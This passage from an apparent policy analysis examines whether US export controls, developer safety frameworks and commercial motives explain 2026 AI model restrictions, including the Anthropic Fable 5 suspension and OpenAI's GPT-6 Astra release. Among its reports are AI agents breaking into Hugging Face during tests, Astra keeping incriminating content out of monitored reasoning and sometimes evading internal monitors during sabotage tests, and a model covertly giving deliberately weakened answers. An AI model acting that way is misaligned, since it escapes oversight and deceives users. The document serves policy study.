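| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

### Did the order cause the withdrawal?

The best evidence that the directive caused the takedown comes from the hours before it arrived. Officials spent Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model, and then set the 90-minute deadline. The deadline passed at about 2:30 pm, and the models were still online when the directive arrived almost three hours later. Anthropic then took them down in less than five hours. Between noon and 6 pm, the bypass had not become more dangerous and Anthropic had not changed its opinion of it. The new factor was the directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence for foreign access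 and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy seen by Bloomberg and described in News Times (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened that afternoon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had not been told earlier of a national security threat. In both accounts, the models were still online when the letter came.

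Anthropic's own motives explain the withdrawal poorly. If the company had shared the government's worry about harm, it could have acted as soon as Amazon reported the bypass, but it argued instead that weaker models on the market could do the same things. It also had a commercial reason to keep the models online, since it had filed for a stock market listing only weeks before. It does not seem to have withdrawn them to avoid a public quarrel with Washington either, because it announced its disagreement the same evening.

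This comes close to a doubly decisive test. If the order was the cause, the models had to stay up until it arrived and come down soon afterwards, so pulling them at noon or leaving them running all weekend would have ruled that explanation out. The main rival explanation is that Anthropic changed its mind about the danger, but that wouldn't explain why it removed its best product within hours while calling the removal a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of seeing all this is 0.9 if the order was the cause and 0.001 if Anthropic had changed its mind. The likelihood ratio is then 900, or about 29.5 decibels, almost exactly the level that Fairfield and Charman suggest calling decisive. Someone who started at even odds would now put the probability that the order was the cause at about 0.999.

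Fable 5 returned the day after the controls ended, but this is weaker evidence of the government's influence than the timing suggests. Anthropic had also changed its safeguards during those 18 days, so a company that was only waiting for a fix might have followed the same timetable. The partial clearance of Mythos 5 is better evidence. Lutnick's letter of June 26 dropped the licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put their number at more than 100. Anthropic then began restoring access for those organisations. A worried company might also have started with trusted partners, but it is very unlikely to have chosen the same organisations as the government on its own.

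The government kept some influence after the order ended. According to a second letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), neither model needed a licence any longer. On the same day, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners would get Mythos 5.

### Foreign nationals only

The directive covered only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the term excludes US citizens and lawful residents, so they could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide so that it could comply without checking users' nationality.

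The order was therefore enough to end foreign access, but it ended American access only because Anthropic also lacked nationality checks. It still counts as a cause of both losses under the NESS test, because the checks had been missing since June 9 without affecting users. A developer with reliable identity checks could have obeyed the same order and kept many of its American customers, so the size of the effect depended partly on what Anthropic's systems could do that Friday evening. Officials had earlier asked for a fix or a complete withdrawal, so the result was closer to their request than to the order's text.

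The order also worked even though no court had confirmed that it was lawful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a named company immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that using a model over the internet is an "export". A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that one of the provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

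Anthropic complied with the directive on June 12, without waiting for a court ruling. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on June 23. Because the restriction lasted only 18 days, the threat of penalties mattered more than the strength of the legal argument. A permanent licensing system on the same legal basis would have to survive in court.

### The new classifier

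During the talks, Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gives no figure. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers any request to Fable 5 that the classifier blocks.

Anthropic would probably have blocked the technique eventually. In the month before launch, it had doubled the staff working on these safeguards. It had also started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study bypasses, although it said this carried "real costs" with customers. Amazon's report had reached Anthropic before it reached the government, so the staff who handle such reports would have seen it anyway.

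They might not have treated the bypass as urgent. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it thought the bypass only unlocked requests within that margin. In its tests, every other model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the code that Fable 5 had written for Amazon's researchers. After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, based on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own account, this bypass added almost no ability to existing tools, so staff using that scale would have had little reason to rush.

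US officials told Anthropic that the order's restrictions would end once it had dealt with their concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. With its best model offline, Anthropic had a strong incentive to finish the classifier quickly and to accept false alarms that it might otherwise have spent longer reducing. The order therefore probably determined when the classifier arrived and how strict it was. How much time the order saved is a guess, since nobody has published Anthropic's plans from before June 12. If Anthropic loosened the classifier soon after the controls ended, that would suggest the classifier had been stricter than the company wanted.

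The classifier may not have been what satisfied the government. Lutnick explained publicly that the two sides had worked on Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. If that verdict applied to the old safeguards too, the government's own testers rated them more highly than the order implied.

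Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with official testers, computing power for the testers' research, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. Some of this would have happened without the order. Anthropic had been working with official testers for nearly two years, and on May 5 NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, had described expanded testing agreements with developers. The promise of a team to monitor bypass reports around the clock looks more like a response to the events of June 12.

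### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI received only a request to limit GPT-5.6 while the government worked out how to test such models. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 26 OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part.

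OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest route to a wide release within weeks. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks later", and it came on July 9, after 13 days.

OpenAI might have released the model in stages even without the request. Axios reported that the company knew it might need to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to cap the number at around 20. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that test thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Neither piece of evidence is very strong. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month, so they may have led it to expect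 a staggered launch, and it published its own reason on the day it announced the restriction.

The request most clearly affected who could use GPT-5.6 during the preview. It delayed general release by 13 days at most, and by less if OpenAI would have held a preview anyway. It may also have changed the product. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but he didn't say whether the changes concerned the safeguards.

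Anthropic refused an informal demand on June 12, and OpenAI accepted one two weeks later. The order against Anthropic may explain the difference. Just after the shutdown, one person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" from then on. But complying was also less disruptive for OpenAI, which had to delay a new model rather than withdraw one that customers already used, and OpenAI had been cooperating with officials since before the shutdown. The case therefore can't show how well requests work when companies don't expect a refusal to lead to an order.

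### How voluntary is the executive order?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the directive to Anthropic. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict and how compulsory the testing should be.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability. The tests don't cover biology. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to select those partners with officials.

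The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This clause limits only what agencies may do under that section, not their powers under other laws, and Commerce soon used export law to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Officials gave accounts of the policy that are hard to reconcile. One told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. In July a source said the government had given OpenAI a "green light" for GPT-5.6 after tests by CAISI. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

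Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company that was free to decline still had good reason to fear receiving a letter like Anthropic's. Law firms advised their clients with this in mind. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the scheme as voluntary in form but with substantial machinery behind it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Cooperating did not guarantee that a company would avoid such a letter. Anthropic had told the government about the June 9 launch several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company, and government testers had tried Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks.

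The finished framework remains secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta reviewed a draft in Washington on August 4, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had finalised the text in August but still not released it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covers.

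This secrecy makes later releases harder to interpret. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. It may have done so because of the executive order, because of what happened to Anthropic, or because such testing was already common. Outsiders haven't seen the framework, so they can't check whether a release matches it in a detail that would suggest the framework influenced the developer.

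### The security case and its critics

The argument for acting quickly rests on the ability of Mythos-class models to find unknown weaknesses, even in software that experts have examined for decades, and combine them into a complete attack without human help. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believed a bypass could put these abilities in foreign hands, the cautious choice was to suspend access first and settle the technical dispute later. A mistaken suspension deprives users of access for some weeks, while a successful attack on a bank or a power grid may do irreversible damage. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though it could not establish what evidence they had.

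How well the argument applies to Fable 5 depends on what the bypass revealed, and the public evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific, though its own staff carried it out. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending software need to ask. The government has not published a technical case in reply.

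There is no good evidence that either intervention reduced the risk. Models that could reproduce the reported results stayed on sale throughout. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and the ban on foreign employees could have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on a fix. No one has published a count of attacks before, during and after the 18 days, and such a short period would reveal little. The known break-ins by frontier models that summer, at Hugging Face and elsewhere, came from the developers' own tests, so limiting customers' access would not have stopped them.

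Many critics accepted that the government should be able to block a dangerous model but objected to how it had acted. Amodei had called for such a power days before the directive, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. His answers would be better evidence of what caused the order than the anonymous accounts available so far.

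Some suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied any connection. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests the government was not only punishing Anthropic, though officials treated OpenAI more gently. The NSA had reportedly pushed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given a Mythos model to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. If so, Amazon's report may have influenced the timing of the order more than the decision to issue it.

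Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers may become less open with the government. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw they had found, and within days their discovery had helped take the product off the market. The next company to find a flaw may not report it. Standing rules could make companies less afraid to report flaws by specifying in advance which ones justify a shutdown and how long a developer has to fix them. Lutnick's letters specified neither. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" in the letter that partly cleared Mythos 5, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

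Developers couldn't have prepared for criteria that nobody had stated, so the June cases provide little evidence about the effects of rules that companies know months ahead and build into their plans. Any effect of California's SB 53 or a company's own framework would come mostly from that kind of preparation. The speed of events on June 12 is also weak evidence of how those rules work, because Commerce could cut off most of the world's users with one letter and threaten criminal penalties, and SB 53 gives California neither power.

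## What follows when developers hold back without a rule, or release despite one?

In almost every case so far where a developer held back, there was also a requirement or request for restraint. These cases alone can't show that requirements matter. Suppose developers add a safeguard in 8 of 10 releases that a rule covers. If they also add it in 8 of 10 releases that no rule covers, the rule seems to have no effect. If they add it in only 1 of those 10, and chance alone decides which releases the rule covers, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability of at least (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.875 that the rule was responsible for a given safeguard. Distinguishing these situations requires data on releases without a rule, because the results under the rule are the same in both.

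Too few developers have held back without a rule, or released despite one, to estimate how often either happens. But a single case of the first kind shows that rules aren't necessary for restraint, and a single case of the second shows that they aren't sufficient.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have that ability first.

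Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The rest of the card supports this. Anthropic assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research under the version of the policy adopted that February, but covered hacking in a separate part of the card. It judged the catastrophic risks under the policy to be low, and expected the risk from novel biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

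The policy did affect the same model's biology safeguards. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon. It applied real-time classifiers and controlled who could get exemptions from them, and it listed both measures as safeguards under the policy. In the same document, Anthropic said the policy was not the reason it restricted access to the model.

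Anthropic's denial that its policy led to the decision is more believable than a claim of credit would have been, because the company had promoted the policy for years and could have used a dramatic example of it working. Anthropic did have one reason to deny the policy's role, since a decision based on a requirement might look like a precedent for the next model. The footnote is also narrow. It doesn't mention the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic keeps for legal purposes, which defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. But SB 53 is an unlikely cause, because it gives the state no power to block a release.

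### Did Anthropic hold it back for the reason it gave?

Sceptics offered two other explanations: Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone, or it wanted the publicity.

A small programme saves computing power, and Anthropic wrote that its decision was "largely" due to the model's hacking abilities, so it may have had other reasons too. But a company that was only short of computing power could have raised the price or capped usage, and would have had little reason to care whether its partners used the model for cybersecurity or accounting.

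Anthropic's next releases, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shared one underlying model and presumably cost about the same to run. Yet Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and restricted only Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. A shortage of computing power can't explain that difference, though it might explain part of the two-month wait if Anthropic gained capacity in the meantime.

The publicity explanation also has some support, because withholding Mythos Preview made it sought after. Axios reported that the White House was still negotiating for access while only a few agencies, including the National Security Agency, had it. But test results also supported the claim that the model was dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts,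 and no earlier model had ever completed it. Holding back also had a commercial cost, since OpenAI was offering governments a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

These results don't rule out a wish for publicity, because a company can fear a model and also enjoy the attention. Anthropic still had a choice despite the danger. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in the institute's tests, yet GPT-5.5 was on the market by June. Fear of hacking best explains Anthropic's decision to hold back, and the other two motives may have made that decision easier.

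### A Chinese developer removes training data

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, cancelling about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor's 33%.

Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, so anyone can now run it without the company's monitoring. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that still work once the weights are public, though a skilled user could train some of it back in.

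No rule appears to have required the removal. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of many public-facing services to pass a security assessment, but they mainly concern illegal content. SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on companies with large revenues and may not have applied to Moonshot. The EU's duties apply to foreign companies that offer a sufficiently capable model in Europe, even if its weights are open, but they don't specify what to leave out of the training data.

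Pressure from Washington fits the timing better. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Moonshot also had reason to worry about its access to American chips, which Chinese developers used through data centres abroad. The Business Times later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. In June, the US government had already used export controls against an American model because of its hacking abilities. Moonshot would therefore gain from showing that it took the danger of such abilities seriously.

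No public evidence connects the removal to these pressures, and Moonshot may simply have feared misuse. Because Moonshot's reasons are mostly inferred, the case is weaker evidence of restraint without a rule than Mythos Preview, where Anthropic expressly denied that its policy required the decision.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 came into force. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group alleged that the release broke the law.

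The dispute is over whether a High cybersecurity rating alone requires these safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the safety report published with the model that they are needed only when the rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safety report was meant to clarify it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

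Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked this autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

In July 2025, OpenAI was unsure whether ChatGPT agent needed the High safeguards and applied them as a precaution. In February 2026, it had no definitive test of autonomy but treated the additional safeguards as unnecessary. A framework that leaves doubtful cases to the company's judgement allows either decision.

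The timing of the clarification also counts against OpenAI. It could have narrowed the requirement openly by amending its framework, as SB 53 allows, but instead it offered an interpretation on the day of the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to follow a plan that it chooses and may change, and to be honest about it.

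California has taken no public action over the release. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state's November suit against OpenAI is about other conduct.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI's framework allowed the release, as OpenAI says. If the Midas Project is right that it didn't, OpenAI went ahead despite a legally binding promise, and the state has not publicly punished anyone for it. Still, OpenAI thought the wording important enough to explain in public, which a company that ignored its framework would have had no reason to do.

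### What OpenAI's framework required for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The rating does not forbid a release, and OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are adequate.

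| What the framework requires at Critical | What OpenAI did in August and September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Announced stricter controls and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them |
| Safeguards during development | Isolated test environments, encrypted model weights, and monitored all of Astra's use of tools |
| Safeguards before release | Leadership judged them sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |

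OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. It listed the new controls in the same post, so it could argue that the framework no longer called for a complete halt. Outsiders cannot check whether the controls were adequate on that day, or how much of Astra's earlier training would have met them.

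OpenAI expanded its monitoring of Astra when the model received the rating. It already required monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after August 7 OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so the extension required substantial additional computing power. The abrupt change on the day of the finding is moderately good evidence that the threshold influenced OpenAI's decision, although alarming test results could have prompted the same change.

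In a better-known delay, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and wrote that its new approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Some of OpenAI's restraint that summer therefore went further than its own framework required.

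### How OpenAI released it

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. The company launched the model two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get access within days.

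OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary customers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to write code demonstrating an attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a special form of access for defenders. OpenAI had a commercial interest in both withholding these abilities from ordinary customers and offering them to defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

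The safeguards had known weaknesses. One new system checks Astra's written reasoning for signs that it is about to exceed its instructions, but Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of that reasoning. When testers told Astra to attempt certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. However, it stayed within security limits much more reliably. In a test modelled on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. The framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no formula for weighing such results against each other.

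OpenAI could have defended a lower rating for GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular tested the model before release and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed every challenge in the hardest class. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' trials, in which Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system. It accepted the stricter rating on mixed evidence, as it had for biology in 2025.

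Later tests support that choice. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates Critical, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12.

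The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The results are good evidence that the models are dangerous without safeguards. They don't show whether the safeguards on the commercial versions are good enough, and both releases depend on that judgement.

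### Where OpenAI drew the line in biology

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology, the same rating it gave ChatGPT agent more than a year earlier. To check for Critical capability, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model can predict how viruses and proteins behave. Astra scored below the danger threshold on all four. It came closest on predicting which variants of a harmless virus's shell would assemble properly, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

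OpenAI introduced three of the four tests with Astra, set their marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and called those marks preliminary. There is no sign that it chose them to avoid the higher rating, since Astra did little better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the four tests. But a company that writes the threshold, picks the test and sets the mark has a lot of freedom over when its own rule applies. OpenAI has begun planning safeguards for a model that reaches Critical in biology.

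### Do these cases show that rules have no effect?

Mythos Preview shows that developers can hold back without a rule telling them to. Rules could still make a difference, just as smoking causes most cases of lung cancer even though some people who get it have never smoked.

Anthropic's behavior in April 2026 is also weak evidence of what a company without rules would do. It had spent more than two years testing models for dangerous abilities, writing up the results and building safeguards under its policy. Staff who had learned to ask whether a model was too dangerous to sell could easily ask the same about its hacking abilities, even though the policy set no threshold for hacking. If they did, the policy contributed to a decision it didn't require. But the same people might equally have been this careful without a policy, and the system card doesn't show which explanation is right.

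OpenAI's framework does not prohibit releasing a model with sufficient safeguards, so the release of GPT-6 Astra did not break a rule against release. A rule that requires safeguards first has worked when a model launches with strong ones. GPT-5.3-Codex is a better candidate for a case where a rule failed, though that depends on the meaning of a disputed phrase.

A more troubling possibility is that a framework sometimes makes release easier. Anthropic, which had no written standard for a model that could hack, kept Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI's framework set out a process for launching such a model, and the company completed it and released Astra within four weeks of announcing that the model might be Critical. Executives may find it easier to approve a dangerous product once the risk has been judged acceptable under a set procedure. Two decisions by different companies, five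 months apart, are weak evidence for this, especially as safeguards improved in between. The Safety Advisory Group's records would be better evidence. If its members seriously considered keeping Astra from the public and dropped the idea because the framework's conditions were met, the framework made OpenAI less cautious.

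## Could commercial, reputational or liability motives explain the safeguards?

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public although no rule required it to, so developers evidently have other reasons for caution. Any of six motives could explain a safeguard or a delay, and each would have some effect that a rule would not.

Customers may demand a safeguard. A bank or hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a model unless its own security staff are satisfied. If customer demand explains a safeguard, we would expect it to appear first in the products those customers buy, and the developer to loosen it when it gets in their way, even if no rule has changed.

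If a developer adds safeguards to protect its reputation, we would expect it to react to criticism within days and to prefer measures that the public can see. The filters that xAI added to Grok 4 six days after launch fit this pattern.

Fear of lawsuits should lead a company to add safeguards against the specific harms plaintiffs allege, starting with those whose victims can sue. It should also make the company careful about what it writes down, because plaintiffs can obtain internal documents. A safety framework has the opposite effect, since it requires staff to record their tests and doubts.

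A developer that matches its competitors' safeguards can be expected to copy new designs soon after they appear, and to loosen its own safeguards when competitors loosen theirs. This behavior can be hard to distinguish from following a rule, because some rules call for copying. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's clearly better protection if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release for this.

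A company short of computing power may limit access to its models and claim that it is doing so for safety. If the shortage is the real reason, the limits should apply to every topic and end when the company gets more chips.

Finally, staff may believe the model is dangerous. Executives may agree, or give way because good researchers are hard to replace. If this belief explains the safeguards, developers would adopt some that go beyond what the rules require, including some that no outsider would notice.

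| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer demand | Contracts or sales emails that ask for the safeguard | Paying customers complain and the safeguard stays |
| Reputation | A change within days of bad press, with no new test results | Equal care where outsiders can't look |
| Fear of lawsuits | A safeguard that tracks the allegations in a complaint | A safeguard that comes before anyone could sue |
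| Matching competitors | Internal comparisons with a rival's safeguard | The company stays strict after rivals relax |
| Limited computing power | Quotas on all use, which end when capacity grows | Limits on dangerous topics only |
| Staff conviction | Protests or resignations when managers propose to drop it | The safeguard disappears as soon as the rule does |

### Why did Fable 5 block biology?

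Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a good case for comparing these motives. When a user asked it almost anything about biology or chemistry, a classifier passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's earlier classifiers covered only a narrow set of weapons-related questions, but the new ones also caught ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. After the model returned from its suspension in July, some users complained that it censored basic biology, according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026).

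On August 7, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that, in its tests, cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer everyday health questions and help clinicians more. It still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic attributed the original block to its decision to launch early. A precise classifier takes time to build, partly because legitimate research can look like an attack. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The company wrote in August that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". In its June launch post, it had already written that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at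 the cost of overly broad safeguards".

Anthropic had at least three options in June: wait for a precise classifier, launch at once with a crude one, or launch at once with the narrow classifiers it already had. The commercial motive explains why it didn't wait, since it had a new flagship model and a stock market listing under way. But the existing classifiers would have allowed an equally early launch and annoyed far fewer customers, so Anthropic must have had some other reason to choose the crude classifier, which blocked most of biology.

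The commercial motive also fits the narrowing in August, which helped the largest group of users on the least dangerous questions. It fits less well with the remaining blocks, because these also affected drug companies, which are valuable customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes a separate route to access that the company later offered to vetted life-science organisations. Vetting lets Anthropic sell to these customers, but a developer interested only in sales would not have required them to apply.

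The block probably cost Anthropic little revenue overall, since more than 95% of Fable sessions in its early data involved no fallback of any kind. Anthropic's willingness to bear that cost is therefore only weak evidence of conviction.

Limited computing power explains the limits on subscriber access, but not the biology block. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* (2026) reported that subscribers would get the model at no extra cost until June 22 and would then need to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity. Those limits applied whatever the user asked about. The biology block affected a small share of sessions, and Opus 4.8 still had to answer them, so the block can't have saved much computing power.

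### A safeguard that changed in two days

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction on helping people build frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what users ask or refuse openly. By June 11, Anthropic had replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback.

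Anthropic's apology, quoted by Willison (2026), gives speed as the reason for this design too. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company had thought it could launch sooner with a hidden safeguard, which it could target more narrowly.

This restriction could also have had a competitive motive, because it made Fable 5 less useful to rival developers. Anthropic said it worried that the model might speed up companies with weaker safeguards. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) allows that both motives may have played a part and considers either one legitimate. The competitive motive doesn't explain the biology safeguards, because the people Anthropic turned away there were mostly customers.

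The quick reversal is good evidence that public criticism can change a safeguard, though Anthropic changed only its form and kept the restriction. Complaints about the biology block had no such immediate effect, and Anthropic took until August to rewrite the classifier's rules, consult experts, and retrain and test it. A company that cared only about criticism from users would probably have loosened the block sooner. Anthropic might still have kept it to avoid blame for a biological attack, and the public evidence can't distinguish that motive from concern about the attack itself.

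### What did Anthropic's policy require?

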